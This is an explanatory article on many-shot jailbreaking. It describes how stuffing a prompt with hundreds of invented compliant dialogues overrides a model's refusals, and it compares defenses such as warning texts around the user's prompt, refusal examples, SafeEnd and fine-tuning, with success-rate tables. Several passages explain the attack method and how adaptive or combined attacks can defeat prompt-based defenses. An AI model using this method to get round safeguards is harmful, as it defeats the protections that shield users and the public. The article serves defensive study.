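# The prompt change that cut many-shot jailbreaking from 61% to 2%

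## What is many-shot jailbreaking, and how is its success measured?

Many-shot jailbreaking is an attack on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. The attacker fills one prompt with many invented dialogues in which an AI assistant complies with harmful requests, then adds a harmful request of their own. After enough of these dialogues, a model that would normally refuse the request tends to answer it. Anil, Durmus and colleagues described the attack in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (April 2024). Most of them worked at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and they ran most of their tests on Claude 2.0, a 2023 model. One of the defenses they tried, a warning placed before and after the user's text, cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

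A jailbreak is any prompt that gets a model past its safety training. Developers first train a language model to continue text of every kind, including harmful text. They then fine-tune it with further training that changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) describes the usual two stages: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it earns reward for them. During fine-tuning, the model acquires what *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls refusal mechanisms, which let it identify harmful requests and decline them. This training makes harmful answers improbable, but most of the knowledge behind them stays in the weights, and a jailbreak makes those answers probable again.

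Many-shot jailbreaking became practical only when context windows grew. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At the start of 2023, a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. Anthropic's announcement of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), puts the largest windows about a year later at 1,000,000 tokens or more, the length of several long novels. A window that size has room for hundreds of invented dialogues, while the earlier ones could fit only a few.

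### The attack prompt

As a harmless example, suppose developers have trained a model never to give away the ending of a film. If a user asks how a certain thriller ends, the model politely refuses. To get around this, the user writes a long fake transcript containing questions about a couple of hundred other films, each followed by an answer that spoils the ending. Each invented question and answer is one shot. The user puts the question about the thriller last and sends the whole transcript as a single prompt, laid out so that the spoilers look like the model's own earlier replies.

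The real experiments used questions that Claude 2.0 would normally refuse. Anil and colleagues had another model, one not trained to be harmless, write the compliant answers. The plain form of the attack also required access to the API, which lets programmers send text to a model from their own software, because the consumer apps ChatGPT and Claude.ai gave users no way to insert an invented dialogue history. This limited who could use the attack as described, but any developer with an account still could.

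The attack appears to exploit in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Ackerman and Panickssery give the standard example of a prompt that pairs English words with their French translations, which leads the model to translate the next English word without being told to. In a many-shot prompt, the examples show an assistant answering every request.

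### Attack success rate

The more intuitive of the two measures in this research is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test questions that the model answers instead of refusing. To calculate it, Anil and colleagues used a refusal classifier, which was Claude 2.0 itself with about a dozen hand-labeled examples in its prompt. It sorted replies into refusals and potentially harmful answers, and it matched the human labels on about 98% of 2,000 hand-labeled replies.

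The main test questions came from a set of about 10,000, which a model had written to break the usage policies of large AI companies. They fall into four categories. Anil and colleagues give the success rates on Claude 2.0 in full in the version of the paper for NeurIPS, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference:

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated |
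|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Anil and colleagues say that the attack fails at 5 shots and works "consistently" at 256. The table suggests that "consistently" means in every category, not on most attempts, because at 205 shots the attack had some success in every category but still failed more often than it succeeded in the violent one. They also saw no plateau in prompts of up to about 70,000 tokens, though the evidence is weaker for the discriminatory category, which gained only three points over its last step. All the figures are multiples of 1/256, so each cell presumably rests on 256 questions, which would give a rate near 50% a standard error of about three points. Anil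 and colleagues don't report error bars. They argue in the NeurIPS checklist that showing the same trend on several datasets is more useful than a precise number on one.

Other kinds of bad behavior took fewer shots. Anil and colleagues asked Claude 2.0 ordinary, friendly questions after a run of shots in which the assistant insulted the user. Its rate of insults passed 50% at around 8 shots and 90% at 256. They also asked several models yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy. Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B all gave the undesirable answer close to 100% of the time after about 128 shots. A one-word answer is easier to elicit than several paragraphs of usable harmful advice, so these scores are stronger evidence that the attack works on other companies' models than of how dangerous it is there.

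All of these models are old now. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that safeguards have since become more robust, pushing attackers toward more complex jailbreaks.

### The HarmBench test

Success rates from different papers are rarely comparable. Mazeika and colleagues found that one neglected setting, the maximum length of the model's reply, could change the measured rate by up to 30%. They built HarmBench, a public collection of 510 harmful behaviors with a standard procedure for scoring attacks, to set such choices in advance. Of these behaviors, 200 are text requests with no image or extra document attached.

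A separate group on the Anthropic team ran many-shot jailbreaking on those 200, with its own code and a slightly different way of building the prompts. At 128 shots, the attack succeeded on 31% of them. The highest success rate the HarmBench team had measured on Claude 2.0 was 2%, using PAIR, a method in which a second language model writes the prompts. (This is unrelated to the 2% measured with the warning.) Combining many-shot jailbreaking with other known jailbreaks raised the rate to around 40%.

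The comparison is slightly uneven because the team used GPT-4 as the judge instead of HarmBench's own classifier. The two judges agreed on 91% of a large sample. When they disagreed, GPT-4 had usually labeled the response harmless, so the 31% is probably lower than HarmBench's classifier would have given. The gap between 31% and 2% is too wide for the choice of judge to explain. Anil and colleagues call this an unofficial replication, which seems fair because it guards against a bug in the original code but was run by co-authors of the paper. Outsiders could not rerun the main experiments, which used proprietary models, code and data.

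### Negative log-likelihood and the power law

Attack success rate has a blind spot at the low end. Between 1 and 4 shots the table would show almost nothing but zeros, even if each added shot were bringing the model closer to giving in. Anil and colleagues therefore used a second measure, negative log-likelihood, which says how improbable the model finds a given answer. They take a harmful question q\* with a ready-made harmful answer a\*, put n shots in front of the question, and read off the probability P that the model assigns to that answer:

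NLL = average of −log P(a\* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q\*)

The average covers many questions and many sampled sets of shots. If the model is certain to give the answer, the value is 0. A probability of one half gives 0.69, and one in a thousand gives 6.9. A lower value means the answer is more probable, which is better for the attacker. The values for all the tokens in an answer are added together, so the totals for long answers run into the hundreds.

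When the totals are this large, even a big drop in negative log-likelihood may not mean the attack works. A fall from 500 to 450 multiplies the probability of the answer by an astronomical factor, but still leaves it far too improbable for the model ever to produce word for word. The model might give some other harmful answer instead, or it might keep refusing. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, negative log-likelihood fell steadily as they added shots, while the success rate stayed close to zero over most of the range. Negative log-likelihood is therefore useful for seeing a trend early, but the success rate is the measure of whether the attack works.

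The trend that Anil and colleagues found is a power law. For n shots,

NLL = C · n^(−α) + K

C sets the height at which the curve starts, and so reflects how resistant the model is when the prompt contains few shots. The exponent α measures how fast additional shots reduce that resistance. K is the floor that the curve approaches as the prompt gets longer. When K is zero, the curve is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, with α as its downward slope, so the literature often calls C the intercept and α the slope.

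Some invented numbers show why the difference matters. If C is 100, α is one half and K is zero, the value is 100 at one shot, 50 at four and 25 at sixteen, so each fourfold increase in shots halves the resistance. If C doubles to 200, the attacker needs 64 shots to reach 25, four times as many as before. If C stays at 100 and α is halved to one quarter, reaching 25 takes 256 shots. If α is zero, extra shots have no effect. A defense that only raises C makes the attacker write a longer prompt, and the fine-tuning that Anil and colleagues tried had mainly this effect. To stop the attack at every length, a defense has to flatten the slope (α) or raise the floor (K).

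The formula is an approximation and has no finite value at zero shots, although people often describe the intercept as the model's resistance with no shots. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues fit a modified curve that levels off at both ends and follows the data better when there are few shots. Ackerman and Panickssery reproduced the basic power law on Llama-3.1-8B with up to 48 shots. Panickssery also co-wrote the original paper, but the model is open, so anyone can repeat the measurement.

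### Why the shots work

The power law is also the main evidence that the attack relies on in-context learning. Anil and colleagues gave Claude 2.0's base model growing numbers of examples from six ordinary datasets, including trivia questions and commonsense puzzles, and measured how improbable the correct answers were under the model. The resulting curves also followed power laws. The similarity is only suggestive, because different processes can produce curves of the same shape, and Anil and colleagues claim just "some evidence".

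Anil and colleagues add a toy model to show what could produce such a curve. One component of the network averages information from every shot. Each shot gives a noisy estimate of the task, which is roughly "answer whatever the user asks", and averaging more shots reduces the noise. The gap between the expected success rate and its limit is then proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of shots. This is a power law with an exponent of 1. They leave it to later work to check whether real models work this way.

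Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models needed fewer shots to reach a given probability of success, and their exponents were larger. Anthropic points out that larger models also tend to be better in-context learners, at least on some tasks, which would explain the result. But the team also got a good fit from a formula in which size has no effect on the exponent, using an older family of models on two ordinary benchmarks.

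Kim and colleagues doubt that in-context learning fully explains many-shot jailbreaking. They tested open models from the Llama and Qwen families with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that the length of the prompt mattered more than the content of the shots. But most of their prompts also began with an instruction to drop the safety rules, so their results partly show how a long prompt makes a model more vulnerable to a different jailbreak. On Claude 2.0, the content of the shots did matter. Anil and colleagues could not get deceptive answers with shots about discrimination only, but shots from every category except deception worked about as well as the standard attack. If only length mattered, the discrimination shots should have worked just as well. Kim and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because they took their shots from public datasets, while Anil and colleagues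 generated new ones. Length and content could also both matter, to different degrees in different models.

To the extent that the attack works through in-context learning, it is hard to train away, because users rely on the same ability whenever they show a model a few examples of the output they want. Anil and colleagues warn that protecting a model from harmful examples without weakening its response to useful ones "may prove challenging".

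## What exactly cut the success rate from 61% to 2%?

Anil and colleagues cut the success rate from 61% to 2% by placing two short, fixed warnings around the user's text, a method they call the Cautionary Warning Defense. This is a form of prompt modification, which means changing a user's prompt before the model reads it. The model's weights stay the same, and it still receives the invented dialogues in full. The test was a first check on whether any change to the prompt could stop many-shot jailbreaking, and they left measuring the side effects for later.

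### The two warnings

The modified prompt consists of an opening warning, the shots, the harmful question and a closing reminder, in that order. The opening warning is a four-sentence paragraph. It tells Claude 2.0 that the upcoming question may be an attempt to trick it into going against its "core values", and that it should reflect before answering and may refuse. It adds that the question may also be harmless, so the model should weigh the intent. The closing reminder is one sentence in parentheses, asking the model to reply only if this doesn't conflict with its principles.

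The two texts total about 70 words, while the longest attacks ran to about 70,000 tokens. Neither text mentions invented dialogues or names a forbidden topic. The defense therefore relies on Claude 2.0's existing safety training to identify what conflicts with its principles, and would presumably work less well on a model with weaker training.

The warnings are easy to deploy because a developer's software can add them before and after whatever the user sends, without checking whether the text contains shots. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, Anil and colleagues call the defense "closely related" to self-reminders, an earlier method from Xie and colleagues (2023) that adds an instruction to behave safely.

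Anil and colleagues don't explain why so little text had such a large effect. The closing reminder may matter most, because it is the last thing the model reads before it replies. In the shots, an answer directly follows each question, and the reminder also breaks that pattern by coming right after the final question. Both explanations are speculation, because the paper reports results only for the two warnings together. It also doesn't report how many wordings were tried, or whether the final one was chosen using the same test questions. If it was, the 2% probably slightly understates the attack's success rate.

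### Why examples of refusals did much less

The team compared the warnings with an existing method, In-Context Defense, which, like the attack, relies on the model learning from examples in the prompt. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposed putting a few harmful requests, each followed by a refusal, before the user's text so that the model would pick up the pattern of refusing. One or two examples were enough in the paper's experiments. On Llama 2, the method cut the success rate of GCG, an attack that adds an optimized string of characters to the request, from 21% to 0%.

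Wei and colleagues also offer a theory of why so few examples suffice. They treat a model's output as a mixture of a harmful distribution, with weight λ, and a safe one, with weight 1 − λ. Each example shifts the mixture toward the distribution it resembles. To bring the expected harm within ε of the safe distribution's level, it is enough to have k refusals, where

k ≥ (1/Δ) · (ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε))

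Here Δ measures how easy the two distributions are to tell apart. For an attacker who wants to reach the harmful distribution, the middle term is ln(1/λ) instead. If λ is 0.01, that term is about 4.6 for the attacker and 0.01 for the defender, so the defender needs fewer examples.

The theorem covers prompts in which all the examples are of one kind, but in a many-shot attack, up to hundreds of compliant answers follow the defense's refusals. To test the defense, Anil and colleagues took 20 harmful questions from outside the test set, recorded Claude 2.0's refusals and checked them by hand. They put the same 20 pairs before every attack prompt. At 205 shots, the success rate fell only from 61% to 54%, and the reduction was minor at every other length too.

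A rough calculation suggests that 20 refusals would have about this much effect against 205 compliant shots. If each refusal cancels one compliant shot, the equivalent of 185 remain. Without a defense, the average success rate over the four categories of harmful question rose from 46% at 128 shots to 59% at 205, so going back to 185 would lower it by about three points. The actual fall was seven points, which is larger but still small. Anil and colleagues accept that more refusals might help, but they consider a defense that must grow with the attack impractical. By contrast, the same 70 words of warning kept the success rate low at every length they tested, from 8 shots to 205.

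### Which questions do the figures cover?

The paper describes the test questions in two different ways. In the appendix, Anil and colleagues write that they picked 256 harmful questions from all the categories. In the main text, they attribute the 61%, 54% and 2% to the deception category alone. The NeurIPS version repeats both descriptions, so it doesn't show which is correct.

In the main experiments by Anil and colleagues, the undefended attack at 205 shots succeeded on 72.7% of deception questions and on an average of 59.2% across all four categories. The 61% is much closer to that average than to the deception rate, which suggests that it may also be an average across categories.

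The 54% figure also supports this reading. If deception made up exactly a quarter of the set, it had 64 questions, and no whole number of answers out of 64 rounds to 54%, because 34 answers give 53% and 35 give 55%. With 256 questions, all three figures are possible. This isn't proof, because the categories may not have been equal in size, and a small sample of deception questions could have given an unusually low rate by chance. Still, the headline figures probably cover all four categories, and "deception" in the main text is probably a mistake.

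### How precise is the 2%?

Anil and colleagues report only percentages for this test. If each one rests on 256 questions, the counts and the statistical uncertainty are roughly as follows:

| Defense at 205 shots | Success rate | Harmful answers out of 256 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 156 | 55% to 67% |
| In-Context Defense | 54% | 138 | 48% to 60% |
| Cautionary Warning Defense | 2% | 5 | 0.8% to 4.5% |

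The 2% therefore represents about five answers. If the figures come only from deception questions, and those were a quarter of the set, it represents one answer out of 64, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 8%. Even then, chance could not explain the fall from 61%.

Chance could explain the result for In-Context Defense. The difference of 18 answers is about 1.6 standard errors if the two samples were independent. They probably weren't, since both conditions seem to have used the same questions, which would make the comparison more precise. The small reductions at other lengths also suggest a real effect, but they are weaker evidence if those prompts ended in the same questions too.

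The scoring adds another source of error. The refusal classifier disagreed with human labels about 2% of the time, which is about as large as the reported success rate. If it mistook 2% of refusals for harmful answers, it would have flagged about five replies even if the model had refused every request. It could also have missed some harmful answers. Anil and colleagues don't break the errors down by type or say whether they checked the classifier on replies to prompts with the warnings. They also don't report reading the five or so flagged replies, which would have taken a few minutes. The safest reading is that the warnings cut the success rate to a few percent at most.

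### The announcement described a different kind of defense

In the announcement of the research, Anil and colleagues attribute their success to methods that involve "classification and modification of the prompt". Prompt classification means using a separate model or rule to decide whether a prompt is suspect. In the condition that produced the 2% rate, they added both warnings to every prompt without classifying it first, and used a classifier only to score the replies.

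The wording misled at least one news outlet. Live Science's *'Jailbreaking' AI services like ChatGPT and Claude 3 Opus is much easier* attributes the 2% success rate to a new layer that would "classify and modify the prompt" before the model read it.

The announcement also compares the approach to a system for election questions, which Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) had described in February. That system uses a classifier and a set of rules to identify election-related queries. If a user in the United States asks for voting information, a pop-up offers to send them to TurboVote, a resource from the nonpartisan organization Democracy Works. Anthropic chose to redirect users because Claude was not trained often enough to stay current on specific elections and might invent an answer. Anthropic later confirmed that it had introduced the pop-up, and in May 2024 it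 added one for users in the European Union that links to the European Parliament's elections website.

Both systems add information without retraining the model, but they have little else in common. The election system depends on a classifier to select the right queries and shows its message to the user, whereas the Cautionary Warning Defense gives its message to the model without selecting queries.

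The announcement may still be accurate. It refers to "methods" in the plural, attributes the 2% to "one such technique", and mentions variations of the attack "that might evade detection". Anthropic may have been developing a classifier to decide which prompts should get a warning. But Anil and colleagues published no results for a combined system, and the 2% doesn't measure how well one would work.

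A classifier would spare most ordinary users the warnings, but any attack it missed would reach the model without them. If it caught 90% of attacks and the rest succeeded at the usual 61%, the overall success rate would be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 61%, or about 8%. To keep the rate below 3%, the classifier would have to catch more than 98% of attacks.

### What the test left out

The biggest gap in the evidence is that all 256 questions were harmful, so a defense that made Claude 2.0 refuse every request would have scored even better than the warnings did. The opening warning's line about harmless questions was presumably meant to limit over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), but Anil and colleagues did not measure whether it worked. Nor did they check whether the warnings made Claude 2.0 less useful in other ways, for example by weakening its response to a long prompt full of legitimate examples.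 They leave these trade-offs to future work, and wrote in the announcement that they were still studying them, including for the new Claude 3 models. In the NeurIPS checklist, they nevertheless call their defense "an effective mitigation", which their evidence supports only for the attack's success rate.

Anil and colleagues also report no adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defense. They tested the warnings against standard many-shot prompts. Elsewhere in the paper, they made the attack stronger by combining it with other jailbreaks, but they give no results for those combinations against the warnings. Real attackers could design prompts to get around the warnings, since the paper prints both in full.

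The test covered only one model, Claude 2.0, and one kind of bad behavior, answering harmful questions. Other researchers later tried similar defenses elsewhere. The separate experiments on insults and undesirable personality traits did not include the warnings.

It is also unclear whether the defense would work on much longer prompts. Anil and colleagues tracked negative log-likelihood for fine-tuning, but they give only success rates for the warnings, and these can miss a gradual weakening. A rate that stays low up to 205 shots could mean that the warnings stop the model from learning the pattern, or that they raise its initial resistance so far that 205 shots are too few to overcome it. If the 205-shot prompts were the ones that ran to about 70,000 tokens, each shot was roughly 340 tokens long, and a context window of 1,000,000 tokens would hold nearly 3,000 shots.

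## Does the warning hold up elsewhere, and what does it cost users?

No published study seems to have rerun the Cautionary Warning Defense on Claude 2.0 or any other model. Ackerman and Panickssery tested fine-tuning and other changes to the prompt. The evidence therefore comes from similar defenses. It suggests that a short text after the user's question can stop the standard attack on other models with little downside for ordinary users, but that text placed only before the shots does little against long prompts.

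### Self-reminders for ChatGPT

The defense most similar to the two warnings is the self-reminder, which puts one instruction to be responsible before the user's text and another after it. *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2023) tested it before many-shot jailbreaking was known.

Xie and colleagues combined 58 jailbreaks from a public website with 10 harmful requests to make 580 prompts. The self-reminder cut the average success rate on ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, from 67% to 19%. On GPT-4 the rate fell from 20% to 5%, and on Llama 2 from 14% to 5%. It helped much less on Vicuna, an open model with little safety training, where the rate fell from 87% to 70%. This fits the expectation that Anthropic's warnings would work less well on a model with weaker safety training.

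These jailbreaks were at most several hundred words long, so they are weak evidence about prompts with hundreds of shots. A side experiment by Xie and colleagues is more relevant because some of its prompts contained an invented reply from ChatGPT, and a many-shot prompt can contain hundreds of such replies. The experiment tested jailbreaks meant to make ChatGPT reveal people's email addresses. The self-reminder cut the success rate of an ordinary jailbreak from 63% to 21%, but only from 93% to 80% when the prompt also contained the invented reply. The researchers suggest that the reply weakened the reminder.

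Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025), in *PANDAS*, tested the self-reminder against many-shot jailbreaking itself, with 50 harmful questions on Llama-3.1-8B. With the reminder, the success rate fell from 2% to 0% at 8 shots and from 48% to 42% at 64, but rose from 42% to 44% at 128. Each question is worth two percentage points, so no change exceeds three questions, and these differences could easily be chance. They describe the reminder only as a system prompt (instructions a developer places before the conversation), so they may have left out its closing half and tested something like Anthropic's opening warning alone.

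### SafeEnd puts a refusal after the question

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) reported much better results with a defense called SafeEnd. It adds one example after the user's question, consisting of a vague request for help getting past security checks and a two-sentence refusal. The example is the same for every prompt and model. Like Anthropic's warnings, SafeEnd requires no classifier and no change to the model's weights.

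The team compared it with In-Context Defense, here using ten examples of refusals, and with two fine-tuning methods, MTSA and MUSE. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights, so they tried those two only on the open models. The success rates of many-shot jailbreaking on HarmBench were:

| Defense | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 39.5% | 10.2% | 10.5% |
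| In-Context Defense | 55.0% | 34.0% | 9.7% | 9.8% |
| MTSA (fine-tuning) | 28.0% | 16.5% | not tested | not tested |
| MUSE (fine-tuning) | 25.0% | 14.5% | not tested | not tested |
| SafeEnd | 4.2% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 4.2% |

SafeEnd also worked on AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, where it cut the attack's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 74.8% to 4.5%. Against a stronger version of many-shot jailbreaking developed by Ma and colleagues, it cut the success rate on HarmBench from 68.0% to 4.5%.

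It is unclear how many shots these rates represent. The paper's table lists 32, but according to the text accompanying a figure, Llama-3.1-8B reached 63.5% at 64 shots. According to the same text, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 22.0% at 32 shots to 39.5% at 256, whereas the table lists 39.5% at 32. The table may therefore show each model's highest rate at any prompt length. This wouldn't change the ranking of the defenses as long as Chen and colleagues tested them all on the same prompts.

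Two other features of the results call for some caution. SafeEnd cut two unrelated multi-turn attacks to exactly 0.0% on all four models, from rates as high as 100%, and defenses rarely work that well. The 4.2% is also surprisingly low for HarmBench. Ma and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answered 26% of HarmBench's requests with no attack, largely because a quarter of them involve copyright, where most models comply. The two teams may have used different subsets, and Ma and colleagues gave the model three tries at each request. If the requests were the same, though, SafeEnd both canceled the attack and made the model refuse requests it would normally answer. The code is public, so other researchers can check.

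### Why the position matters

Chen and colleagues tested the example at different positions in the prompt, and this is the most useful experiment for understanding Anthropic's result. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded 58.0% of the time with the example at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle of the shots, and 4.2% with it after the final question. The AdvBench rates were 69.0%, 51.2% and 4.5%. The paper gives no error bars, but a gap of more than 50 points between the start and the end is far too large to be chance.

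Anthropic's two prompt defenses also differed in where they placed their text. In-Context Defense put its refusals only at the front and lowered the success rate by seven points, close to the five and a half points from SafeEnd's example in the same position. The Cautionary Warning Defense also put a sentence after the question, and it nearly stopped the attack. This supports the guess that the closing reminder caused most of the drop, and suggests that the opening paragraph contributed little, although it was several times longer.

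The comparison doesn't prove it, because SafeEnd uses an example of a refusal instead of a warning, and Chen and colleagues did not test Anthropic's text or Claude 2.0. Xie and colleagues also found evidence against it. When they split the self-reminder in two, the opening half alone protected ChatGPT better than the closing half alone, and using both halves worked best.

Prompt length could explain why the two findings differ. In the ChatGPT test, the opening reminder came only a few hundred words before the reply, while in a long many-shot attack, tens of thousands of tokens separate them. The self-reminder also failed on Llama-3.1-8B at 64 and 128 shots, which fits this explanation if the reminder was only at the start of the prompt. Testing each of Anthropic's warnings alone at 205 shots would show whether the explanation is right.

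Chen and colleagues have their own theory of why one refusal can outweigh many harmful examples. They looked at the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads, and plotted them for the same harmful question after different numbers of shots. With 1 shot, the activations resembled those for other harmful requests, which the model refuses. As the number rose to 16, they moved steadily toward those for harmless requests. The team argues that each shot acts like a small step of fine-tuning on harmful data, and that the refusal acts like a step in the opposite direction:

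ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harm(x) + ΔZ_safe(x)

Here ΔZ(x) is the total shift in the activations for question x, ΔZ_harm(x) is the part due to the shots, and ΔZ_safe(x) is the part due to the refusal. They argue that ΔZ_safe(x) is large because safety training has taught the model to give many different harmful requests the same response, a refusal, so a single refusal produces a concentrated shift.

The formula doesn't explain the position result. A sum is the same in any order, so the refusal should work about as well at the start as at the end. Models like Llama also process text from left to right, so text after a question can't change the activations already computed for that question, only what the model does next. A simpler explanation fits the data better: the model gives extra weight to the last text it processes. That would apply to a warning as well as to an example.

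### Larger models resist the standard attack better

Many-shot jailbreaking succeeded only about 10% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro without added defenses. Longer prompts did not help the attack much on two other large models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, where it succeeded 10.7% and 12.1% of the time at 256 shots.

A warning can help less on models like these, since even a perfect one could lower the rate by only about ten points. The undefended rates may partly reflect safety filters the companies run alongside their models. They also don't show that the models were hard to jailbreak in general, since the two multi-turn attacks succeeded on GPT-4o between 46% and 100% of the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the models people use now.

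### What a warning costs ordinary users

A developer who adds a warning to every prompt adds it mostly to harmless ones, so even a small side effect matters. If one prompt in 10,000 were a many-shot attack, and the warning caused one extra refusal for every 1,000 harmless prompts, users would lose about ten good answers for each attack attempted.

The best measurements of over-refusal come from SafeEnd. Chen and colleagues used XSTest, a set of safe questions that look dangerous on the surface, and OKTest, a set of everyday questions that a model should answer. The shares of harmless questions that the models refused were:

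| Defense | Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | Llama-3.1-8B, OKTest | Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest | Qwen2.5-7B, OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 8.0% | 19.3% | 1.6% |
| SafeEnd | 9.2% | 8.4% | 19.7% | 3.2% |
| MUSE (fine-tuning) | 28.0% | 17.0% | 25.6% | 11.6% |

SafeEnd raised the refusal rate by less than half a percentage point in three of the four tests. In the fourth, it doubled Qwen2.5-7B's refusals of everyday questions, though from a very low level. On these two small models, the prompt change was safer than fine-tuning and led to far fewer refusals.

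SafeEnd also had little effect on general ability. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average over seven benchmarks fell from 33.9 to 33.6, compared with 32.1 for MUSE and 31.3 for MTSA. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 78.1% to 77.8%. All 28 benchmark scores across the four models fell, by 0.1 to 0.7 points. The drops are reassuringly small, but it is odd that no score rose, because random variation would normally push a few up. SafeEnd added only about 0.05 seconds of delay for a 64-shot prompt.

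An example of a refusal may have different side effects from a warning, and the only direct evidence on warning-like texts is older. Xie and colleagues ran ChatGPT on twelve language tasks with and without the self-reminder. Scores for summarization and translation changed by less than half a point. The largest drop, from 72.9% to 69.0% accuracy, was on a task that asks whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They think the reminder made ChatGPT more cautious, so it sometimes chose "neutral" when one of the other two answers was correct. The score rose from 79.9 to 82.6 on a task that asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. ChatGPT also used more words to stress its own responsibility, which could annoy users.

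None of those tasks included harmless questions that look dangerous, which a warning seems most likely to affect. Anthropic's opening warning may be more likely than the self-reminder to make the model refuse such questions, because it tells the model that the user may be trying to trick it. A nurse asking about lethal doses, for example, might get more refusals. Xie and colleagues tested a version of the self-reminder with a warning tone, which still blocked attacks well, although a praising tone did slightly better. They compared the tones only on attacks.

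There is also no evidence on how these defenses affect long prompts full of legitimate examples, such as a few hundred customer emails with the correct label for each. SafeEnd lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by less than half a point on two long-context benchmarks, but these test how well a model answers questions about long documents, not how well it learns a task from examples.

### Attackers who adapt

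All of these results could be worse under adaptive attacks. Anil and colleagues found that many-shot jailbreaking still worked, and seemed to work slightly better, when they changed the format of the dialogues. They don't report testing the warnings against reformatted dialogues or against many-shot jailbreaking combined with other jailbreaks. Reformatting alone may not help an attacker much, because the warnings never mention dialogues. Combinations seem more dangerous, because one of them raised the success rate at every prompt length they tried.

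Attackers may not need harmful examples. Kim and colleagues found that long prompts can weaken a model's refusals even when the filler is harmless or meaningless. A filter that looks for harmful examples would find none in such a prompt, while a warning attached to every prompt would still be present. But nobody seems to have tested Anthropic's warnings against harmless filler.

The evidence on adaptive attacks is mixed, and the newer results are worse. Xie and colleagues wrote two simple attacks to get around the self-reminder, which mostly withstood them. Chen and colleagues tested no attack designed to beat SafeEnd and list adaptive attackers as future work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes. It reports that fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two prompt-based defenses,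 while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. One of those defenses repeated the user's request after the untrusted text, so putting the request last did not protect the model against adaptive attacks.

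## How does changing the prompt compare with fine-tuning and with classifiers?

Anil and colleagues got a much better result from the warnings than from fine-tuning, but they scored the two methods differently, and later researchers had more success with fine-tuning. Classifiers have the best evidence of working against determined attackers, though Anthropic's main tests of them cover only questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

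### Fine-tuning in the Anthropic paper

Anil and colleagues first checked whether ordinary safety training protects a model against many-shot jailbreaking. They measured the attack's power law at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They tested insults in both stages and deceptive answers only in reinforcement learning. Training made the bad answers less likely when the prompt contained few shots, but adding shots still raised their probability as fast as before. In the formula NLL = C · n^(−α) + K, training raised the intercept C and left the exponent α and the floor K roughly unchanged.

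Reinforcement learning could have caused part of the rise in C without making the model any safer. It tends to make a model put more probability on its most likely answers, which leaves less for all the others. The team ran extra experiments to rule this out as the main cause.

The researchers then trained models on the attack. For the supervised version, they paired attacks of up to 10 shots with harmless replies, and added harmless many-shot prompts with good replies. They tested the fine-tuned model on prompts of up to 30 shots. For the reinforcement learning version, they took an early snapshot of Claude Instant, another Anthropic model, and replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with attacks of up to 10 shots. A preference model, which scores replies, penalized the harmful ones.

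Both versions raised C and barely changed α. Devoting up to half of the reinforcement learning prompts to attacks made no qualitative difference. Anil and colleagues concluded that none of their fine-tuning methods gave "long-term relief", but left open whether a different kind of fine-tuning might.

### Why the exponent matters more than the intercept

An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose K is zero and the attack succeeds once the negative log-likelihood falls to 1. The number of shots it needs is then

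n = C^(1/α)

If C is 8 and α is 0.5, the attack needs 8² = 64 shots. Doubling C to 16 raises that to 16² = 256. Halving α to 0.25 instead raises it to 8⁴ = 4,096.

256 shots take up about 87,000 tokens, at roughly 340 tokens per shot (an estimate from Anthropic's longest prompts). That fits in a window of 1,000,000 tokens, but 4,096 shots would need about 1.4 million and wouldn't fit. Anil and colleagues accept that raising the intercept might be enough for a model with a limited context window, but other jailbreaks can lower it again. If an attacker found one that cut C from 16 back to 8, the attack would need only 64 shots.

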